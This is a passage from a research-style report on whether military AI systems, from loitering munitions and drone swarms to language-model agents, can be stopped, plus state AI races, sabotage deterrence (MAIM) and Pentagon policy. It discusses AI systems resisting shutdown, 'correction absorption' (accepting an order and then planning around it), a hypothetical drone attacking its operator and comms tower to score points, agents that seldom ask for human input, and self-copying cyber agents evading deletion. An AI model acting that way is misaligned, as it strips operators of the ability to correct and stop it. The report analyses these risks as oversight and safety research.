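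| Does shutdown lower its chance of success? | Yes, until impact | Yes | Less if other drones take over | Less if a person or a copy takes over |
| Does obedience outweigh the goal? | It has no goal of obeying | It has no goal of obeying | Depends on the design | Usually, in tests |
| Why might it be hard to stop? | No link after launch | Speed | Numbers and replanning | Possibly a reason of its own |

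The Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. Bostrom's argument would apply to a more intelligent munition of this kind until the moment of impact, even though it fulfils its goal by destroying itself. If it had a 0.8 chance of finding a radar in its remaining two hours, an order to abort would reduce that chance to zero, so it would have a reason to stay on until it hit one.

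The Harpy has no reason to resist an abort, because it follows a signal and doesn't plan around being stopped. It has no operator after launch, so nobody can recall it. Its successor, the Harop, sends video to an operator who can call off the attack. The Harop is easier to stop because of this link, not because of its goals.

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. ARI quotes a description of the code in Patriot and the Navy's similar Aegis system as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes". Engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The program did not act to keep itself running, but people had very little time to catch its mistakes. A missile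 flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so an operator who takes eight seconds to recognise an error has two left to act.

### How a swarm fills its gaps

In October 2016, American fighter jets released a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones over California. The swarm had no leader and adapted as drones joined or dropped out. An enemy would find such a swarm hard to stop because other drones can replace the ones that are shot down. But the software may not distinguish a drone the enemy destroyed from one its operator switched off. If an officer stopped the three drones nearest a hospital, three others might take their place.

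Stopping every drone at once is also hard. Suppose each of 103 drones has an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving a stop order. On average, about five would keep flying, and the chance of all 103 stopping would be about 1 in 200. Repeating the order would help if random noise caused the failures, but not if a hill blocked the signal.

A drone swarm's planning software could have a reason to keep drones where stop orders can't reach them. This would happen if the software chose routes to keep as many drones as possible in service, counted drones stopped by the operator as losses, and could predict where stop orders wouldn't reach. Designers could remove that reason by not counting the operator's stops as losses.

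*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a kind of disobedience that a commander would miss by looking only for refusals. Sahoo calls it "correction absorption", in which an agent formally accepts a correction and then plans around it. In the paper's invented example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three of them treat the data as genuine, and the commander tells them to disregard the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere.

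Sahoo says this failure has no equivalent in older military automation, since a pre-programmed targeting system cannot absorb a correction. Sahoo would test for it by occasionally sending small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, then measuring how much the drones' behaviour changed. The idea is sensible, but the mission's figures only illustrate the method and don't show how often real drones would behave this way.

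### Language models on the staff

A language-model agent comes closest to meeting all five premises. It can follow a goal over many steps and reason about what would happen if someone switched it off. Schlatter et al. and Palisade Research also found that some models interfered with shutdown in the laboratory.

The most prominent military example is Anthropic's Claude. According to ARI, news reports in early 2026 described American forces using it in a raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran. In Iran, they used it through the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects of interest in drone footage. Maven identifies possible targets, and people decide what to do about them. Nothing in these reports suggests that Claude could have stopped anyone from switching it off.

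Whether an agent can affect its shutdown depends largely on what it is connected to. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) studies an agent for military staff work that can only request consequential actions. A monitor sits between the agent and the systems it acts on, and a separate executor carries out the requests. An agent that tried to avoid being shut down would still have to get a harmful request past the monitor. The monitor can stop such a request only if it recognises the harm, which is easier to spot in a request to delete the shutdown program than in a misleading summary in a report.

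An agent can also affect whether it is shut down through what it tells people. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that language-model agents take over some of the initiative in targeting because they can decide when to seek human input. Designers can write rules about when to ask, but the model still has to interpret them. An agent that rarely asked would give its commander fewer chances to notice a problem and stop the agent.

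Cyber operations could satisfy the premises most fully. Suppose an army puts an agent inside an enemy's network, where defenders try to find and delete it. The army would want the agent to hide, copy itself and replace any copies the defenders removed. A stop order would have to travel through a network that the enemy partly controls. The agent would have a lasting goal, understand that it could be deleted and have many ways to avoid deletion, so the army would depend almost entirely on its willingness to obey.

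### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about what he presented as a simulated drone test. TWZ's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of his talk. In his account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it lost a chance to score whenever the operator said no. Hamilton said it responded by killing the operator.

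He said trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it responded by destroying the communication tower the operator used to tell it not to fire.

None of this happened. After the story spread, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said the service hadn't run any such simulation. TWZ noted that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at one base, but Hamilton was the only source for the story, and he withdrew it. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact found no evidence that the incident had occurred, though it couldn't verify every simulation the Air Force had run or establish who had come up with the thought experiment.

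The story still illustrates how a scoring rule can reward an attack on the chain of command. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator would forbid three of the strikes. If the drone may fire unless someone says no, it scores 7 with the operator alive and 10 with him dead. A penalty of more than 3 points for killing the operator would protect him, but if the penalty doesn't cover the tower, the drone can still score 10 by destroying it. This is the problem Bostrom raised, that an agent might take steps its designers hadn't thought of.

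If the drone instead needs permission for every strike, it scores 7 with the operator and nothing without him, so it has a reason to protect both him and the tower. According to the society's summary, the operator gave the "final go/no go", so it is puzzling that the drone could fire at him at all. TWZ asked whether the software could rewrite its own limits, and why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible.

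Even if the drone needs permission, it could still manipulate the operator, gaining three points by exaggerating the threat from the sites he would otherwise spare. But this is probably easier to guard against than a missile, since officers can compare the drone's reports with other evidence.

Hamilton also said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome", which goes too far. The arithmetic shows which action would score highest, but not that a trained drone would find it. The simulation would have to let a missile destroy the operator and the tower, and destroying them would have to stop the vetoes. The drone would then have to try this during training or be able to predict that it would work, and the Patriot's fixed code could do neither.

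Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, use another invented case. Commanders recall a unit after a situation calms down, but the system ignores them because its objective is to "defend at all costs". They conclude that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons. Much of their paper is about algorithms that classify targets, though, and a classifier has no plan that a recall could interrupt. Their scenario requires a system that understands the recall but gives it less weight than the objective, and they don't test whether any weapon does this.

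### Whether resistance to an enemy carries over

An army that uses a planning system will want it to survive the enemy's attempts to stop it. The main worry about training it to do so is that it may learn to resist anyone who tries to stop it, including its operator. As with the video-game agent and the coin, the same training could teach either of two lessons. If every attempt to stop the system during training comes from the enemy, "resist unauthorised shutdown" and "resist shutdown" lead to the same behaviour.

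Adding a few genuine orders to the training may not be enough. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 shutdown attempts in training come from the enemy and 10 from the operator. A system that always resists is right 99 per cent of the time but never obeys its operator. Trainers would need to weight genuine orders much more heavily and send them under the same conditions as the forgeries.

Chin raises a more general form of the worry. Developers want agents to persist, because an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project, but one that persists too much will resist correction. For a drone, setbacks might include a blocked route, a lost signal and a jammed sensor. A stop order also prevents the drone from finishing, so it has to learn to treat the order differently from other obstacles.

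Different kinds of survival training should have different effects on how easily an operator can stop a drone. Learning to restore a broken link makes a drone easier to stop, while learning to distrust messages or continue without contact may make it harder. A drone trained to dodge missiles is also harder for its own side to shoot down as a last resort, because that skill carries over even if the drone has no motive to disobey.

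Biyani and colleagues provide some evidence on both sides. When models had no signature check, there was a trade-off between obeying open orders and rejecting hidden ones, as we would expect if general suspicion made models harder for anyone to stop. But most of the disobedience disappeared when the models had a named operator to trust and could check the operator's signature. On the second set of coding tasks, Fable 5's rate of failing to stop fell from 23.0 per cent to zero, Kimi K3's from 29.1 to 3.9, and Qwen 3.8 27B's from 47.5 to 11.7.

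Fable 5 is the most encouraging case because it ignored nearly all the hidden requests, yet its caution towards strangers didn't stop it from obeying a verified operator. Qwen is less encouraging because it accounted for most of the failures in which a model called the request suspicious. The models rarely used the signature check in those cases, so the check couldn't help.

This evidence is still indirect. The two sets of runs also differed in their instructions and in how often the researchers interrupted each task, so the signature check may not explain all of the improvement. On the same tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed slightly more often with the check (8.5 per cent) than without it (6.7 per cent). More importantly, Biyani and colleagues compared models from different companies rather than training a model to resist an enemy and testing whether that changed how it treated its operator.

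Researchers could test directly whether training a model against enemy interference makes it more likely to disobey genuine stop orders. They would take two copies of the same model, give only one this training, and then send both genuine stop orders. If the copy without the training disobeyed 1 per cent of the orders and the other disobeyed 2 per cent, researchers would need to send each copy about 2,300 orders to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

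Sahoo suggests how the problem could spread through a swarm even if each drone behaved reasonably. One compromised drone acts strangely, so its neighbours become defensive and less willing to accept corrections. This makes them look strange to their own neighbours, which also become defensive. If each defensive drone makes an average of 0.5 others defensive, an incident involves about two drones in total. If that average is above one, the defensive behaviour could spread through most of the swarm. Sahoo recommends that drones report strange behaviour to an operator instead of escalating their own defences, though this requires a working link.

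Sahoo's proposed remedy carries some risk of its own. As the operator's control weakens, the rules progressively restrict what the drones may do. At the second-lowest level, they allow "self-preservation only" and require explicit authorisation for every action. That requirement is essential because without it the drones would act to protect themselves just when their operator was least able to stop them.

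Training can also make models easier to correct, as Anthropic's success in reducing blackmail suggests. On the present evidence, a system that resists an enemy doesn't have to end up resisting its operator, provided it can reliably tell them apart and practises obeying as well as refusing. The risk is greatest when jamming prevents it from telling them apart.

### Short missions and busy supervisors

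The case against applying Bostrom's argument to current weapons is that military missions have limits. A munition runs out of fuel within hours, officers decide when to launch it, and engineers test it beforehand. A system with little time, few possible actions and a narrow task has few opportunities to protect itself, even if it has some reason to. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, concludes that the decisive danger "lies not in autonomous rebellion but in tempo asymmetry", by which she means that the systems' speed may settle the outcome before leaders can use their judgement.

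For the Harpy and the Patriot, this is clearly right. It is less reassuring for software that runs continuously. Watson herself contrasts people, who watch in shifts, with AI systems that track ships and update their assessments without interruption. A planning agent that runs for months has a goal that extends much further into the future than a munition's. Speed could also hide disobedience, because if a system makes a hundred small decisions while an officer reads one report, the officer may not notice which of them made a later stop order less likely to work.

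Supervision also weakens as systems become more capable. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, write that people still design American military AI systems, authorise their use and monitor them. But as a system takes over sorting information and ranking options, the person in charge becomes a supervisor who sees what the system has selected. A record of fast, consistent performance makes that person less inclined to question the system. ARI likewise expects supervisors under time pressure to approve whatever the machine recommends.

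Testing has limits too. ARI gives the example of software trained on overhead images of Houston, which wouldn't work well in Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. Similarly, a system might obey every stop order on a test range but fail when orders arrive late, garbled or mixed with forged ones. That failure could be an ordinary error rather than an attempt to stay on, but it would still be a reason to repeat the tests under the conditions an enemy would create.

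Perez concludes that regulators should rely less on an agent's cooperation and more on permissions and outside controls that limit what it can do before anyone needs to stop it. The staff agent with a separate executor is one example. This approach works against both a confused system and one that acts to stay on, so the operator doesn't need to know which it is. But the outside controls also need protection from the enemy, and a drone that operates without a link has to carry them on board.

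### What armies had deployed by late 2026

By December 2026, militaries had deployed most of these technologies, but usually in separate systems. Phalanx guns, Aegis ships, Patriot batteries and Harpy-class munitions had been in service for decades. The drones in Ukraine that could finish an attack without a link to an operator were newer. No published evidence shows that any of these weapons has a goal of staying on.

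Language models were mostly doing staff work. The Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform whose main purpose Annett and Giordano describe as streamlining routine tasks. Claude's reported use through Maven was closer to combat because it helped produce targets, but people still decided whether to attack them. Armies may have cyber agents with more freedom to act on their own, and would have good reason to keep them secret.

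Trevithick (2026) reported in September, in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, that the United States was also planning a command to develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services. Tucker (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command will have earlier work to build on. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

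A language model that directs a swarm is the combination to watch for, because the swarm could carry on after losing members and the model would be a planner that understands what a stop order is. Each drone could pass its own shutdown test while the model reassigned the work of any drone that stopped, so testers would have to send the stop order to the whole system.

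## Rival states that race and threaten to disable each other's AI

A state may try to stop a rival's AI long before anyone puts it into a weapon. The target is then the rival's whole national project, including its data centres, staff and supply of chips. The attacking state wants to disable the project because it fears what the finished system could do, while the rival wants to protect the project so that it can gain those capabilities.

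### Why being first might decide everything

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder could use it to create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level. That body could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

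A country with such an advantage might not use it. For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it proposed international control of them instead of trying to conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how the plan collapsed once Stalin realised that the West could outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Bostrom thinks that much of what holds people back wouldn't restrain an AI. For example, few people would stake everything they own on a 50–50 chance of doubling it. A machine that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it if the odds were slightly better.

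A rival government can't count on restraint from either a machine or its owners. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a signalling game. State A may soon gain a decisive advantage and signals that it wouldn't abuse it. State B sees the signal and chooses whether to start a war before A gains that advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B would lose 100 if A dominated it and 20 if it fought a war that reliably prevented domination. B should then attack if it thinks the chance that A would abuse its advantage is greater than one in five.

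The first superintelligence might not bring such an advantage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, noted in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. They also thought a country could protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do all the research on their successors. If research went ten times as fast, six months would bring five years of progress.

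Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

### A race in which carelessness helps

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first AI. It has five variables:

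- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Armstrong and colleagues model a race to build AI in which each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing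 only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster is now 0.01 more likely in those cases, which reduces the gain by 0.005. The team is still 0.003 better off, so it has a reason to cut safety, and so does the other team.

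Both teams stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of a disaster is then one-half, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution.

In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose

s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table gives the chance of a disaster when *µ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

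| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes a disaster less likely, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects and shared discoveries. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but it can have the opposite effect when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (*µ*) at 6, the chance of a disaster is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

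Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the level of safety the leader can maintain depends on its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, that level is only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would gain by taking more risk and overtaking the leader. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of trust and agreements, so the result doesn't imply that governments should hide their capabilities from each other.

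The teams in this model affect one another only by winning. They can't steal a rival's work, wreck its computers or inspect its laboratory. In the model, a large lead lets the front-runner be careful, but if sabotage is possible, a rival may fear that the same lead leaves it one last chance to attack.

The threat of attack could also make the leading project less careful. Suppose it can finish in six months with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, or in twelve months with a 10 per cent chance. Without interference, the fast plan succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the slow plan 90 per cent. If a rival has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the project each month, those figures fall to 51 and 49 per cent. An owner who thinks losing the project is as bad as a disaster should then rush. But if the owner values a destroyed project at even a fifth of a success, the slow plan is better again. The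 threat of sabotage is therefore most likely to cause haste when governments believe that coming second would be a catastrophe.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence because each expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

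A state could begin by covertly interfering with the training of a rival's model, then escalate if the project continued. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers such a regime a possible default, lists cyberattacks, tampering with models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Starting with the milder measures would give the rival a chance to back down.

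The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to make the project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM therefore doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike, or even that the victim know who was responsible. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. They want rivals to discuss such thresholds in advance and to accept inspections.

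MAIM works only while AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja say they are, because the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, many laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, so each government would in effect leave its rival able to shut its project down. The plan also favours building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

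### Detection, escalation and dispersal

Rivals would have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. They could also miss a real advance, because better algorithms are harder to detect than buildings. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

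Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the red line in a given year. If it does, spies raise an alarm nine times in ten, and if it doesn't, they still raise one one time in ten. Only about a third of the alarms would then be real.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to investigate. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is. The comparison is weak in one respect, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while a recursion could begin inside a data centre with no visible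 change.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the plan for inspections is circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when its threat applies. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, no espionage, cyberattack or missile strike ever stopped AI development altogether.

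A delay could still be useful. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't have to stop every project to be worthwhile, since the threat might push a rival towards less dangerous methods, and protecting against sabotage would take the rival money and time. But if a state believes that the winner will rule the world, a delay of a few months may not deter it. Its rivals would have to threaten something worse, which brings back the risk of war.

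Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of war might deter states from sabotaging a rival's AI. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even riskier. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they say this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

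Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that can't disrupt a rival's project quietly might choose open war instead. This is a good argument for having options short of war, but it assumes those options will keep working. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could spread training over many sites, move it after an attack or hide it underground. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, leaving a dangerously unstable situation. A reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised and open to attack, but this would also expose them to other attackers, including criminals and terrorists.

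Other strategists want to protect AI projects. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, along with formal promises not to attack a rival's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on ideas that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr also draws on the Cold War, arguing that a first strike made no sense then because enough of the other side's weapons would have survived it.

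Unlike a missile submarine, an AI project that is safe from attack keeps developing the system its rival fears. Mazarr responds that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no country will have a single moment when it can dominate the rest. If that is right, hardening projects against attack should calm both sides. But if progress is sudden, a rival that sees a project being hardened may attack before the hardening is finished.

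### Protection that removes the government's own off switch

A government might also need to stop its own country's project, for example if the AI starts deceiving its developers. Some protections against foreign sabotage would make this harder.

| Protection | How it limits foreign sabotage | Effect on the government's ability to stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, staff vetting and security against theft | Keeps outsiders away from the system | Little, or an improvement |
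| Air defences and thick walls | Stops missiles | Little, if officials control the power inside |
| Secrecy | Leaves attackers unsure where and when to strike | Fewer officials know enough to order a stop |
| Many separate sites | One attack can't end the project | Every site has to stop |
| Spare power and backup copies | Lets the project recover from an attack | The project can also recover from a shutdown |
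| An AI that defends itself | Reacts faster than people can | The AI may treat a shutdown as an attack |

Guards and walls protect the off switch along with everything else, so they leave the government's control over its AI intact. Security against theft strengthens that control, because a government can't shut down a stolen copy running in another country.

Dispersal and backups, by contrast, let the project survive damage no matter who causes it. As with the Perdix swarm, officials trying to shut the project down could easily miss part of it. If there were 20 sites and officials had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each, they would have only about a 36 per cent chance of stopping them all. They could improve the odds by keeping a complete list of sites and backups and holding a signing key for stop orders. They would have to guard the list closely, because it would be valuable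 to a foreign saboteur.

An AI that defends itself is the most worrying case because it could use the same skills against its own side, as could a drone trained to dodge missiles. Rendall and colleagues describe how people and a powerful AI could become like two hostile states, each afraid that the other will strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Engineers could reduce the danger by giving the defensive work to a separate, simpler program that always accepts the government's signed orders.

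Hardening an AI against sabotage can also remove a second safeguard, which is a rival's ability to stop the AI when its own government can't. If the government's off switch fails one time in ten, and a rival's sabotage would fail half the time for unrelated reasons, both fail only one time in twenty. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a country's allies would have reason to worry if it might lose control of a superintelligence. But relying on a rival to stop it would be a desperate plan, because the AI might already have copied itself elsewhere and the country under attack might think a war had started.

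Even a perfect off switch is no use if the government is unwilling to press it. If a country is two months ahead and an investigation would take three, a president who believes the winner takes everything will be tempted to let the AI run. Officials who expect sabotage might also blame a foreign attack for damage the AI itself had caused, and strengthen its defences when they should be shutting it down.

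### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom's recent work makes the question of who can pause, and when, more pressing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people already die of disease and old age (Clark, *Import AI 445*, February 2026).

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, someone who would otherwise die within a few decades might accept a large risk of dying sooner for a good chance of a much longer life. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use, which he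 summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. Many philosophers believe extinction is also bad because it prevents future generations from existing, and if they are right, the same risk is much harder to accept.

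The pause would be difficult in a race between states. During it, the leader would have a very capable system that it wasn't yet using, so this is when rivals would have the strongest reason to steal or destroy it. A leader that was three months ahead and paused for six would also expect to be overtaken, unless its rival paused too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause. It also distinguishes between a front-runner that can pause from a position of strength and a laggard tempted to cut corners.

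That paper also describes an argument that the race is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely for both, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so American haste could provoke the race that the United States fears. By July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), a group of forecasters was calling for a "verified slowdown" by both countries.

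Protection against sabotage could make a pause easier. In the earlier example, the owner had reason to rush only because a rival might destroy the project while the owner was being careful. Guards and security against theft would reduce that risk without making the system harder for its own government to stop. Scattering copies across secret sites would reduce it too, but if officials learned during the pause that the AI was dangerous, they would have to find and shut down every copy.

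## Rules on who may stop a military AI

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), covers switching them off. It took effect in January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

### Deactivation and anti-tamper in one directive

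The directive includes the Pentagon's 2020 principle that its AI should be "governable". Engineers must provide "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Trained operators must also have clear procedures for turning a weapon's functions on and off.

The directive also requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. The level of protection depends on how much harm an unintended attack or outside interference could do. Once a weapon is in service, officials must monitor whether it will continue to "avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorized parties".

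These requirements are compatible as long as the weapon can distinguish authorised orders from unauthorised ones. The directive gives no formula for when the weapon can't, so each programme has to decide how many failed stop orders to accept to keep the enemy out.

The directive mentions lost communications only in its glossary, which lists them with jamming and spoofing as possible causes of "failure". Designers have to make failures rarer and less harmful, but the directive doesn't prescribe whether a weapon that loses its link should stop, return or continue. The closest it comes to a default is requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to break off or request further input from the operator. A jammed weapon that couldn't meet those limits would have to break off, because it can't contact the operator. But if its commander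 gave it an hour and the enemy jams it after five minutes, it may keep attacking for the other 55.

It is also unclear how the "governable" principle applies to a drone without a radio. The definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems nobody can override after launch. A timer might count as a means of deactivation, but it would stop the drone at a set time rather than when it started to behave in unintended ways.

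Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Testing only the off switch wouldn't be enough, because a system that plans may have more reason to resist reprogramming than to resist a temporary shutdown.

### Reviews, exemptions and a new command

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new review, so hardening a drone against a new kind of jammer might trigger one.

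The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review and doesn't apply to others at all. The table shows how these exemptions apply to systems like those discussed earlier.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| New attack drone that selects its own targets | Yes | Usually |
| Supervised battery defending a staffed base against missiles | Yes | No |
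| Unarmed drone that maps minefields | No | No |
| Agent that carries out cyber operations | No | No |
| Planning software that isn't part of a weapon | No | No |

The cyber exemption matters most here, because a hidden agent in an enemy's network could meet all five premises of Bostrom's argument. The 2020 principle is worded to cover all the Pentagon's AI, so there should still be some way to deactivate such an agent. But the agent wouldn't go through this directive's tests and reviews.

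The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still have a means of deactivation, but the senior officials no longer check that it has one, and this probably happens when commanders are in the greatest hurry.

The 2023 definitions apparently still applied in mid-2026, since Tan (2026) argued that July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that they needed an update. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would not by itself change them, because the directive covers every combatant command. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants the new command, whose mission is to build unmanned capabilities rapidly, to have "service-like authorities". If those include developing weapons, the same organisation could build, test and use a drone, which would make reviewers outside the command more important.

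Creating the command requires legislation. The two officials leading the project wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### Whether a supplier holds a switch

A company that supplies a military AI is outside the chain of command but may be able to affect whether the AI works. An army may worry that the company will interfere, even though the company, unlike an enemy, doesn't gain when the system fails. In 2026 this worry led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026, describes the dispute in detail.

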